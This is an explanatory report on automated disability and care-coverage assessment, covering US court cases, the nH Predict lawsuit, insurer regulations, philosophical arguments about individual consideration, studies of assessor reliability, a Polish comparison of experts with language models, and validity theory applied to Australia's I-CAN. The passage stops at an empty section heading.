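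The government argued that a list was the only workable method because children have no jobs to measure their abilities against. The Supreme Court replied that an examiner can find out how a child walks, dresses, plays and gets on at school, and that this is no vaguer than judging whether an adult could do any job in the economy. It concluded that a fixed set of medical criteria could never account for the "infinite variety" of conditions and their effects on different people. The childhood test used each child's own medical evidence, but it left out much of what mattered, such as pain and the side effects of medication, and no examiner could go beyond the list.

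*Campbell* and *Zebley* are compatible because the general rules in the two cases served different purposes. In *Campbell*, a judge had to make individual findings about the claimant before using the grid to settle a question about the economy. In *Zebley*, the childhood listings settled the question about the child, with no later step to catch mistakes. The Court in *Zebley* cited *Campbell* for the principle that disability hearings are individualised.

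The Court did not object to listings as such, because adults who matched none could still qualify. Anyone judging an assessment tool therefore has to look at what happens to a claimant after an unfavourable output. Quick Disability Determinations, for example, would resemble the childhood test if SSA refused every claimant the model did not select.

Both cases interpret one statute, and neither establishes a general right to individual assessment. In *Zebley*, the Court contrasted children's benefits with those for disabled widows and widowers, for whom Congress had deliberately written a stricter test. Congress replaced the "comparable severity" standard in 1996, so examiners now apply the children's domain rules described in the previous section under a different law. Neither decision binds insurers or employers. Both are still useful examples because the Court had to say exactly where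 a general rule can replace a judgement about one person.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for UnitedHealthcare's plans using a tool called nH Predict.

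In November 2023, former patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, summarises their case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

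UnitedHealth describes the tool quite differently in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says nH Predict uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much function they will regain and what support they will need when they leave. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, use these estimates to plan the patient's discharge. They can approve further care but cannot refuse it. If they are unsure whether the health plan covers it, they pass the case to a medical director, who must be a physician. The company says only these physicians refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

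Even if all of that is correct, nH Predict still affects patients. UnitedHealth says that coordinators also use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care, though they choose the final dates themselves. A patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage a week earlier than one reviewed on day 21. Helping to set review dates is a much smaller role than making the decision, and it would be defensible if each review were a real assessment of whether the patient still needs care.

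InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relates a claim by the health news site STAT that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If staff worked to such a target, the forecast acted as a rule even though a human made every decision, and staff had little practical freedom to depart from it. These claims come from press reporting about internal documents, and no court has ruled on them.

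The most widely repeated number in the dispute is a "90% error rate", which comes from the complaint. As Potter explains, it is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, for every 10,000 refusals, about 20 patients appealed and 18 won. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make 90 per cent too high for refusals in general. But many patients with good cases may have been too ill to appeal, so these figures don't show that most refusals were right.

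Figures Potter cites show high reversal rates across all Medicare Advantage insurers, not only for this tool. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the 3.2 million refusals of prior authorisation and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. That is alarming in itself, and it makes the 90 per cent figure weaker evidence against nH Predict in particular.

The courts have so far mostly decided the scope of the case. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether it kept that promise. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to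 hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company can withhold the data, rules and source code. In the order, the court expressly postpones deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

According to a 2024 Senate staff report cited in the same order, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court cited the report to explain why older documents were relevant, so the citation is not a finding that the tool caused the increase. naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived together with its software, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

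In *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth denies the central allegations and notes that no court has certified the case as a class action. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and put the trial-ready date at around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September extended a deadline for expert evidence and directed the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines. A trial might not establish how accurate nH Predict is, because the plaintiffs could win by showing that physicians did not really decide, even if the forecasts were good, and could lose even if the forecasts were poor.

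### What regulators require of insurers

Medicare's regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, effective January 2024. When a plan decides whether care is medically necessary, it must apply Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before the plan refuses care as not medically necessary, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the decision.

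In February 2024, CMS issued guidance on how this rule applies to algorithms. A plan breaks the rule if its software decides coverage from a larger dataset instead of from the patient's own history, recommendations and notes. The guidance covers a situation almost identical to the Minnesota case. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it cannot end coverage based on that prediction alone. Before ending coverage, it must reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care.

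Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can practically get it only as an inpatient there. These conditions concern the patient's current needs. An estimate made on admission that similar patients usually leave after 17 days may help a family prepare, for example by booking a stairlift, but the coverage decision on day 17 should depend on the patient's condition that day, which a nurse can assess by checking, for instance, whether the patient can get out of bed.

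California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated health insurers. A tool used to review medical necessity must base its output on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances their provider describes and other relevant information in the record, and must not rely "solely on a group dataset". The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and they must first consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. Federal law largely displaces state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not normally protect a California patient in Lokken's position.

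The ban on relying solely on group data is easy to satisfy, because even a model that used only a patient's age and diagnosis would be using something besides a group dataset. The list of sources the tool must use is more demanding, because it comes close to requiring all the relevant evidence. The physician requirement gives someone the power to depart from the tool's recommendation, but that helps only if the physician uses it. According to Potter, a complaint against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors refused claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. A later section covers how to tell whether human review is real.

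### The argument that a tool must not decide

Behind these laws, and behind much of the public anger over nH Predict, is an argument that can be set out in three lines:

1. A decision with high stakes for a person must give that person individual consideration.
2. A tool trained on data about groups cannot give anyone individual consideration.
3. So such a tool must not make the decision.

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in four settings: medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing and mortgages. Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four. They valued human judgement, an understanding of context and attention to things that can't be quantified, though they also credited automated systems with efficiency and some objectivity. The survey is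 good evidence of what people want, but showing that they are owed it requires a separate argument.

### Is individual consideration owed?

One reason to accept the first premise is accuracy. A decision-maker who considers more of the relevant evidence should make fewer mistakes, and a wrongful denial can make someone lose their home or prevent their recovery. This reason is sound, but it would favour a crude rule if that rule made fewer mistakes than careful individual assessment.

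Defenders of the premise therefore often appeal to respect. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that we treat someone as an individual when we give reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own life and predict their choices without belittling their ability to choose for themselves. On this view, an employer who assumes that a disabled applicant will give up easily wrongs the applicant, even if the assumption is statistically sound.

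Eidelson's account gives limited support to objections against nH Predict, because how fast a 91-year-old's ankle heals has little to do with how he has shaped his life. The account applies better to estimates of whether a patient will keep up with painful exercises or whether a benefit claimant will make the effort to look for work. For most questions about functional capacity, accuracy and a fair chance to present one's case are stronger grounds for individual consideration than respect for autonomy.

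One objection to individual consideration is that it gives officials discretion, which can be arbitrary. Two claimants with the same limitations may get different results because one assessor is generous and the other is in a bad mood. This inconsistency is a real drawback, and it was the reason for the grid in *Campbell*. A rule that treats like cases alike also gives claimants a standard they can read in advance and hold the agency to. The next section looks at research on how consistent human assessors are.

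But the objection counts against unlimited discretion, which few people defend. An agency can require assessors who depart from a rule to write down their reasons and base them on evidence in the file, so that another official can check them. In the example of the hot flat, the assessor would have to record the temperature, what the worker could not do and why ten hours was the right figure. If the same reason kept coming up, the agency could change the rule. A rule without exceptions is also arbitrary, since it treats two people alike even when everyone involved agrees that they differ in a relevant way.

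### Can a tool trained on groups provide it?

A puzzle about statistical evidence in court lends some support to the second premise. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a driver whom a taxi runs off the road at night. Six in ten of the town's taxis belong to the Red Cab company, so a Red Cab taxi was more likely than not responsible. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make the company pay on that evidence alone. They are more willing to hold it liable on the word of a witness who saw a red taxi, even if the witness is no more reliable than the statistic. Thomson's explanation is that, if the witness is right, the taxi's colour caused the testimony, whereas the company's share of the town's taxis has no such causal connection with this accident.

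David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), describe the difference in terms of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. If a green taxi had caused the accident, the witness would probably have reported a green taxi, but Red Cab would still have owned six in ten of the taxis.

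A practical test of an assessment tool is whether its estimate is sensitive to changes in the person's condition. Suppose a patient's wound becomes infected on the tenth day in a nursing facility. The tool is responding to this patient if its estimate rises once the nurse's notes are entered, but if the estimate stays at 17 days, the tool is insensitive to the fact that now matters most. A tool trained on groups can pass this test, so the second premise is false as a general claim. Every predictive model is trained on data from other people, but its inputs can come from the claimant, and tools vary in how much of the claimant's situation those inputs capture.

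An objection to this line of thought is that all evidence about individuals depends on generalisations, as Frederick Schauer argues at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We believe the eyewitness because people who see things in decent light are usually right. A doctor takes the lesions on the warehouse worker's MRI scan as a sign of multiple sclerosis because such lesions indicated the disease in earlier patients. If we ruled out evidence that relies on patterns in other people, we would have no medical evidence left.

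Schauer is right about that, but generalisations are not all equally good for all purposes. "Patients with this fracture usually go home after 17 days" and "a patient who cannot stand unaided needs help to reach the toilet" are both generalisations, but only the second applies to the patient because of something a nurse has just observed. In *We Are All Different* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sensibly concludes that treating someone as an individual is compatible with using statistics about them, provided that one uses all the relevant information reasonably available. This is the demand for all the evidence, and a tool that relies on three facts from a three-hundred-page file does not meet it.

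Group data also face what philosophers call the reference-class problem, which Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson apply to legal evidence in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). Everyone belongs to many groups, and each might have a different average. Lokken was a man, a 91-year-old, a person with two fractures and a resident of Wisconsin, and the average length of stay might differ for each. Narrower groups seem more relevant, but they soon contain too few people. Potter puts nH Predict's database at about six million patients. Matching on twenty yes-or-no facts, each of which halved the remaining group, would leave about six. Models deal with this by assuming that facts combine in regular ways, for instance that a fracture adds about as many days at 70 as at 90. These assumptions may be good, but they are most likely to fail for people with unusual combinations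 of problems, who are common among disability claimants.

Human assessors also generalise. A physiotherapist who expects a patient to need another fortnight is relying on her memory of other patients, perhaps a few dozen, and she remembers the dramatic cases best. Software that draws on six million cases may well predict better. But the physiotherapist can notice something that no form has a field for, such as a patient who manages the corridor only when her daughter is there, and ask about it. Current AI systems can also ask follow-up questions and read free text, so this advantage is smaller than it was when most of this philosophy was written. The ability to consider the individual also does little for a claimant unless somebody uses it. The judge in *Campbell*, for example, could have asked about the shopping but did not.

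A fixed tool cannot depart from its own output. A more complicated model has more exceptions built in, but its training and inputs still determine the result. If the result is wrong because of something they don't cover, the correction has to come from outside the tool, for example from an assessor, an appeal body, or possibly a second system that flags unusual cases and sends them to a person.

### Does the conclusion follow?

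Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if every component of a decision had to give individual consideration. *Campbell* shows that this is not required, because the grid gave Campbell no individual consideration and the hearing was supposed to provide it. The obligation applies to the process as a whole, so a tool trained on groups can contribute a great deal. It can even settle a question outright if the question is the same for everyone or if the result can only help the claimant.

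The last condition explains why the examples treat approvals and refusals differently. The adult listings only screen people in. According to the company, naviHealth's coordinators can approve care but cannot refuse it. SB 1120 restricts refusals, delays and changes but leaves room for automatic approval. This difference is justified because a claimant whom a tool wrongly refuses bears the whole loss and may never appeal, while the cost of a wrongful award is spread across everyone who pays into the scheme. Wrongful awards still matter, particularly where a fixed budget means that one person's extra hours come out of someone else's, so an agency that automates approvals has to check those too.

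The conclusion is also too weak in one respect. It forbids a tool from making the decision, but an organisation can comply by having a person sign every letter. If that person has a target of staying within 1 per cent of the forecast, the signature does nothing for the claimant. A better rule would be that nobody loses a benefit, support or care because of a general prediction unless a person has looked at the claimant's present evidence, has the authority to reach a different result, and would face no penalty for doing so.

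## Human assessors, statistical rules and language models compared

Requiring a person to look at the claimant's present evidence only helps if people judge such evidence reasonably well. An agency should therefore compare an assessment tool with its own assessors, working with their usual files and deadlines. A tool that wrongly refuses one in ten eligible claimants is better than assessors who wrongly refuse two in ten, but worse than assessors who wrongly refuse one in twenty. Agencies rarely know how often their assessors wrongly refuse eligible claimants. The closest evidence comes from a century of research on whether experts or formulas predict events better, and from a smaller number of studies on how often disability assessors agree with each other.

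### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished the data about a person from the method of combining them. Interviews, life histories and test results can be combined clinically, by an expert who weighs them informally, or mechanically, by explicit steps that a computer could carry out. Statistical rules are mechanical rules based on how often something happened to similar people in the past. Meehl asked which method predicts better when both use the same data and the question has only a few possible answers.

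One of his examples was a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who wanted to predict which Illinois prisoners would violate parole. Burgess scored 21 facts about each man as 0 or 1 and added them up, a method as crude as the questionnaire totals described earlier. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were correct 85 and 80 per cent of the time, and their predictions that he would violate it were correct 30 and 51 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for Burgess's method were 86 and 51 per cent, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists classed some as "uncertain".

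*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the later evidence. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were more accurate than clinicians by at least five percentage points in 46 per cent of them, and the two were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in fewer than 6 per cent. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions had similar results, with 52 per cent favouring statistical methods and 10 per cent favouring clinicians.

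Statistical rules have done less well in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that they are rarely better than doctors' judgement. No rule in its comparisons both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients of the disease, whether correctly or incorrectly. There was usually a trade-off between the two. A doctor who has examined the patient may also know things that the rule leaves out, in which case the comparison is between judgements based on different data.

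Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition, because of how the contest is scored. Each prediction *pᵢ* gets a score once the outcome *yᵢ* is known, and the winner is whoever has the best average over all *N* people:

*S*(average) = (1/*N*) × [*S*(*p*₁, *y*₁) + *S*(*p*₂, *y*₂) + … + *S*(*p*ₙ, *y*ₙ)]

Suppose 100 claimants have identical records and 70 of them will return to work within a year. A rule that predicts a return for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who uses only the record to pick 70 who will return and 30 who won't is right 58 times on average (70 per cent of the 70, plus 30 per cent of the 30). The expert can expect to beat the rule only if they know something the record leaves out, or if the future differs from the past on which the rule relies.

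### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of an expert knowing something that a statistical table leaves out. The table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put the chance close to zero.

Facts like this can decide disability cases. Suppose a formula uses the help the warehouse worker has requested so far to estimate how much they need at home. They haven't asked for help with shopping because their sister does it. If she is moving abroad next month, the estimate will be too low once she leaves, and an assessor who hears about the move should depart from it.

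Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions, but he thought their success at it should be measured. For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. If the formula is right 80 per cent of the time overall, the assessor has to find a group of cases in which it is mostly wrong. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a feeling that the claimant seemed livelier than the file suggests probably doesn't. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a wrongful denial does more harm than a wrongful award, an assessor should overrule a refusal on weaker grounds than an approval.

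Language models can now process whole electronic health records, as Recht notes, so a model might well find a social worker's note about the sister. But it cannot use the fact unless someone has written it down, which usually requires asking the claimant first.

### Predicting an event and applying a standard

No later event shows whether a claimant was eligible for a benefit, whereas Burgess could check his predictions against who violated parole. A person who stays unemployed after a refusal may be too ill to work or may not have found a job, and one who does find a job may be working through pain that would have justified an award. The decision also affects the outcome, since a person with no income may have to take work that harms them.

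Meehl's evidence therefore applies directly only to the parts of a disability decision that are forecasts. SSA's examiners make a forecast when they judge whether an impairment will last twelve months, and a statistical rule might well do this better. Other parts are mechanical but not statistical, because they apply fixed rules and involve no prediction. Recht's example is a tax credit, where thresholds for income and expenses determine who qualifies. SSA's monthly earnings limit at step 1 works the same way.

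The remaining parts involve interpreting a legal standard. Under Polish law, for instance, one question is whether a person can meet their "basic life needs" without help. Someone has to decide whether those needs include talking to other people, and data on past claimants cannot settle that. A model trained on past awards would learn how officials have tended to read the phrase, including any mistakes they have made. Software may apply a chosen reading more consistently than people do, but that does not make the reading correct.

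### How far assessors agree

Researchers have mostly studied whether assessors reach the same conclusion about the same claimant, because there is no later event to check the conclusion against. Barth, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability*, found 23 such studies from 12 countries. The studies measured agreement with reliability coefficients, on which 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The median was 0.45 in the 16 studies from insurance settings, where assessors have to take legal considerations into account, and 0.76 in the seven from research settings, where they could disregard them.

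That gap is consistent with legal standards causing some of the disagreement, but research settings also differ in other ways, such as more closely controlled interviews. Reliability was also higher when assessors used a standardised instrument. Some of the insurance studies used actors or short written cases, and Barth and colleagues thought that six of the 16 probably did not generalise to real assessments.

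*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) describes two Swiss studies of real claimants, known as RELY. In both, one psychiatrist interviewed each claimant on video and three others watched the recording. All four then independently rated how much work the claimant could do, from 0 to 100 per cent. Swiss insurers use this figure to calculate the benefit. The first study had 30 claimants. The second had 40, including 15 whose recordings came from the first. Its psychiatrists had twice as many hours of training and made their ratings an average of 41 days after it, compared with 404 days in the first study.

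| Ratings of capacity for alternative work | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coefficient | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Typical error of one rating, in percentage points | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| Pairs of psychiatrists no more than 25 points apart | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| Claimants rated 0% by one psychiatrist and 100% by another | 5 of 30 | 0 of 40 |

In an earlier survey, three quarters of Swiss psychiatrists said that two experts should differ by 25 points at most. Meeting that standard nearly all the time would require a typical error of about 9 points, less than half the typical error in the second study. The psychiatrists nonetheless rated their certainty in their own judgements at more than 7 out of 10.

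It may seem odd that more training reduced the error but left reliability where it was. The coefficient is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from differences between claimants:

reliability = claimant variance / (claimant variance + psychiatrist variance + remaining variance)

Differences between claimants accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in ratings in the first study (457 of 1,060) and 44 per cent in the second (292 of 669). The psychiatrists disagreed less after better training, but they also rated the claimants as more alike, so they were no better at telling them apart. Only 7 or 8 per cent of the variance came from some psychiatrists being generally stricter than others. About half came from neither source, and this remainder includes individual psychiatrists taking a harsher view of particular claimants. Adjusting the ratings of generally strict assessors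 would therefore remove little of the disagreement.

The comparison between the two studies was not randomised, so something other than training may explain the smaller error. The interviewer's questions also seem to matter. *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists* (von Allmen, Kedzia and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same interviews and found that psychiatrists agreed more when the interview covered the claimant's own view of their limitations at work. Many interviewers had barely asked about this, despite their training.

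These results show why a single assessor is a poor standard for judging a tool. If a model's rating differs by 20 points from one psychiatrist's, a second psychiatrist's rating might well have differed by as much. The average of several assessors' ratings is a better standard. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of four psychiatrists as reliable as those in the second study would raise the reliability coefficient from 0.44 to about 0.76. But the average would still be wrong if all four misread the law in the same way.

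### Physicians, psychologists and seven models

An August 2026 study gave human experts and language models the same test. Local boards in Poland decide whether a person is disabled and what help they are entitled to. The most disputed question, known as point 7, is whether the person needs constant or long-term care or assistance because of a substantially limited capacity for independent living. If the board answers yes, the family can receive significant support, which they may need if a parent has given up paid work to provide care. The boards sometimes spend less than ten minutes on an assessment.

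*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 physicians and 17 psychologists with seven language models. The experts read descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, without knowing that the descriptions were fictional. They rated each person's functioning from 1 (significantly impaired) to 5 (very good) and answered point 7. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6-27B were given the same questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

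Each expert judged ten cases, while each model judged twenty because it saw two versions of every case, and it went through the whole set three times. This makes the award rates hard to compare. Physicians answered yes to point 7 in an average of 3.67 cases (37 per cent) and psychologists in 5.35 (54 per cent). The average for the models was 3.57. If that is out of twenty, they awarded support 18 per cent of the time, about half as often as the physicians.

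The figure is probably out of ten. The published table lists 21 sets of model answers (seven models, three runs each), but the study's test statistics are consistent only with 42, which is the number there would be if the researchers had split each run into two sets of ten. If so, the models awarded support in 36 per cent of cases, almost exactly as often as the physicians did.

The evidence that the groups differ is weaker than it looks from the averages. The researchers set a significance threshold of 0.025 for comparing groups. Neither the gap between physicians and psychologists (*p* = 0.036) nor the gap between all the experts and all the models (*p* = 0.043) meets it. The gap between the models and the psychologists is well below the threshold (*p* = 0.003), but that calculation treats repeated answers from seven models as if they came from 42 separate raters. Asking the same model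 again helps measure its consistency but provides very little information about how other models would answer. The experts were volunteers, and some had never sat on a board.

### What counts as a basic need

Physicians and psychologists rated the people's functioning similarly, so a difference in awards would have to come from something else. Interviews with the experts suggest that the likely source is how they interpreted "basic life needs". Most physicians took the term to mean bodily functioning and self-care, such as getting out of bed, walking, eating and dressing. Most psychologists also included emotional needs, relationships and communication. An autistic teenager who washes and dresses alone but cannot tell a stranger what is wrong could get a no under the narrower interpretation and a yes under the broader one.

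Most of the models gave definitions like the physicians'. Only two mentioned psychological or social needs, mainly in terms of making basic needs known or staying safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went furthest, listing communication as a separate need, but it did not award support more often. A model's explanation of a term therefore does not reliably predict how it will decide cases, so an agency would need to test the decisions themselves.

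Wodziński and colleagues call the narrow reading reductionist and point out that the WHO's classification of functioning, the ICF, also covers communication and taking part in social life. But the Polish regulations define a limited capacity for independent living as an "impairment of bodily function" that stops a person from meeting their basic needs without help. The physicians and the models may have absorbed a medical bias or followed the legal text. The study had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it cannot show which group applied the law properly.

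The study also tested whether judgements were swayed by two irrelevant details, the order of the facts and the person's mood in a photograph. The order could matter because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one reads first. Some descriptions mixed a person's strengths and difficulties evenly, while others presented the same facts with the difficulties concentrated near the start. In the photograph test, the same text appeared with a picture of the person in either a neutral or good mood or a visibly bad one. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models. That is mildly reassuring, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect, and the researchers acknowledge that their changes may have been too subtle.

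### Were the judgements inconsistent?

The study's title refers to "decision inconsistency". Wodziński and colleagues expected low ratings of functioning to be accompanied by more awards of support, but they found no significant relationship among either the experts or the models. However, they compared raters by the number of awards each one made. They do not report whether each rater awarded support in the cases which that rater had rated as most impaired.

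Raters can be perfectly consistent and still contribute to a null result on this test. For example, two physicians might each award support only to the four people they rate lowest, with one physician rating every person a point higher than the other does. Each physician's awards follow their own ratings exactly, but their average ratings differ while their numbers of awards are the same, so a comparison across raters finds no connection between ratings and awards. The study's data might contain real inconsistency, but this test cannot establish it.

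The Swiss data offer better evidence about human assessors. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, compared individual ratings from the RELY studies. Psychiatrists had scored each claimant's limitations in 13 areas from 0 (none) to 4 (complete disability) before judging how much alternative work the person could do. Higher limitation scores went with lower estimates of work capacity, but explained only 38 per cent of the variation in those estimates. Among claimants with an average score of 1 (mild limitations), the estimates ranged from 5 to 100 per cent.

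The psychiatrists' training manual said that mild limitations should not reduce capacity for work at all, so many of them cannot have been following it. Some of the spread may be legitimate, because a claimant with an average of 1 can still have a severe limitation in one area. Kunz and her co-authors reply that claimants with one or two severe problems nearly always had others, which pushed their average above 1. Even if that accounts for most cases, a claimant could not have estimated from their own scores what percentage to expect.

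The Polish researchers also gave the experts and the models a questionnaire on intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one may be wrong. The models averaged 41 out of 45 and the experts 29. Scores were not associated with decisions in either group. An agency should give little weight to a model's statements that it is open to correction, and should check whether it changes its answer when given better evidence.

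### One model for every claim

The amount of disagreement between human assessors is the main argument for having one AI system decide, or at least recommend a decision on, every claim in a scheme. An agency could test the system on thousands of old files before using it. It could submit the same file twice, or change only the claimant's sex or the order of the documents, and see whether the answer changed. If the system ignored flare-ups, the agency could correct it once for all later claims. No agency can test and correct several thousand examiners this way. Even after the intensive training in the second RELY study, psychiatrists agreed far less than people in the Swiss system wanted.

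In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) makes a related argument about government agencies in general. Checking each official's decisions costs more as the number of decisions grows, but an agency can reuse one evaluation of an AI system across many decisions. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each system recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, and agencies would need a new legal process for any model change that amounted to changing the rule the model applies. Claimants could also gain, because a lawyer who found a fault in the system could get it fixed for everyone, whereas showing that one examiner made a mistake usually helps one person.

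A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Suppose Poland used one of the models that read "basic life needs" narrowly, and the broad reading is the correct one. Every board in the country would then refuse the autistic teenager, and so would the appeal board if it used the same model. With human experts, the teenager's chances depend on which expert assesses the case, which is unfair, but a second assessor might see the case differently. Disagreement between assessors is also a sign that the standard is unclear, and that sign is lost if every answer comes from one model.

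The current variation between human assessors is still not a good safeguard against misinterpreting the law. People can also apply a mistaken interpretation nationwide, as the US government did for years with the childhood listings in *Zebley*. If a model applies the wrong interpretation, the agency can at least put the right one in the model's instructions and test it again. Wodziński and colleagues gave their models no guidance on how to interpret the law, so their results show the interpretation the models apply by default, not how they could perform with instructions. Someone with legal authority still has to choose the interpretation and publish it, because otherwise the model's training will determine which one it applies.

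How uniform a single system's decisions are also depends on how the agency runs it. In the Polish study, the number of awards varied more between sets of model answers than among the physicians or the psychologists. Some of that variation may come from differences between models, and some from one model answering differently on different runs. Two regional offices that bought different models could disagree as much as two human assessors, and one office's decisions could change when it installed an update.

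Consistency is also easier to test than correctness. Submitting a file twice shows whether the system gives the same answer, but checking whether the answer is right requires a sound reference judgement, which the Swiss results show is hard to get from individual experts. The case for a central system is therefore strongest where the law is settled and the relevant facts are already on file, as with an earnings limit or the dates of documented flare-ups. It is much weaker where officials still disagree about what a standard means, or where the answer depends on something nobody has asked the claimant.

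## What validity evidence a tool needs, with Australia's I-CAN as the example

Two assessors, or two runs of a model, can agree and both be wrong about the claimant. Before an agency relies on a score, it therefore needs evidence of validity, which is evidence that supports the specific way it plans to interpret and use the score. From April 2027, Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support such as home care, therapy and equipment, will start to set adults' budgets using a standard interview and a fixed method of calculation. The interview is adapted from version 6 of I-CAN, which is short for Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. The agency that runs the scheme says I-CAN is validated, but critics dispute this.

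### Validity belongs to a use

In *Validity* (1989), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. This was broader than psychologists' earlier definition, which called a test valid if it measured what it was supposed to measure. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, take the same approach as Messick.

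On this view, a tool is valid only for particular uses. An interview may be excellent for planning a care home resident's week but poor for deciding how much public money the resident gets. Under the *Standards*, an organisation that uses a score in a way nobody has validated must itself justify that use, with new evidence if necessary.

Messick described two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it should measure, as would happen if a support-needs interview didn't cover support needed at night. It can also be affected by something irrelevant, such as how well a relative argues for the claimant.

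Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), proposed that test users write out the whole argument from a person's answers to the decision, then test its most doubtful steps. For a disability assessment, that argument needs five claims:

1. The assessor records the claimant's answers correctly.
2. Another assessor, or the same one on another day, would reach much the same scores.
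3. The scores reflect the support the claimant really needs.
4. The scores justify this decision, such as a particular budget.
5. The consequences of deciding this way are acceptable.

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another. For example, even if assessors always agreed with each other, the agency could not tell from that whether a budget buys enough help.

Some theorists leave the consequences of using a test out of their definition of validity. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), argue that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Whether using the test does any good is then a separate question. An agency has to answer both questions, whether or not it treats the second as part of validity.

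### The interview and its scores

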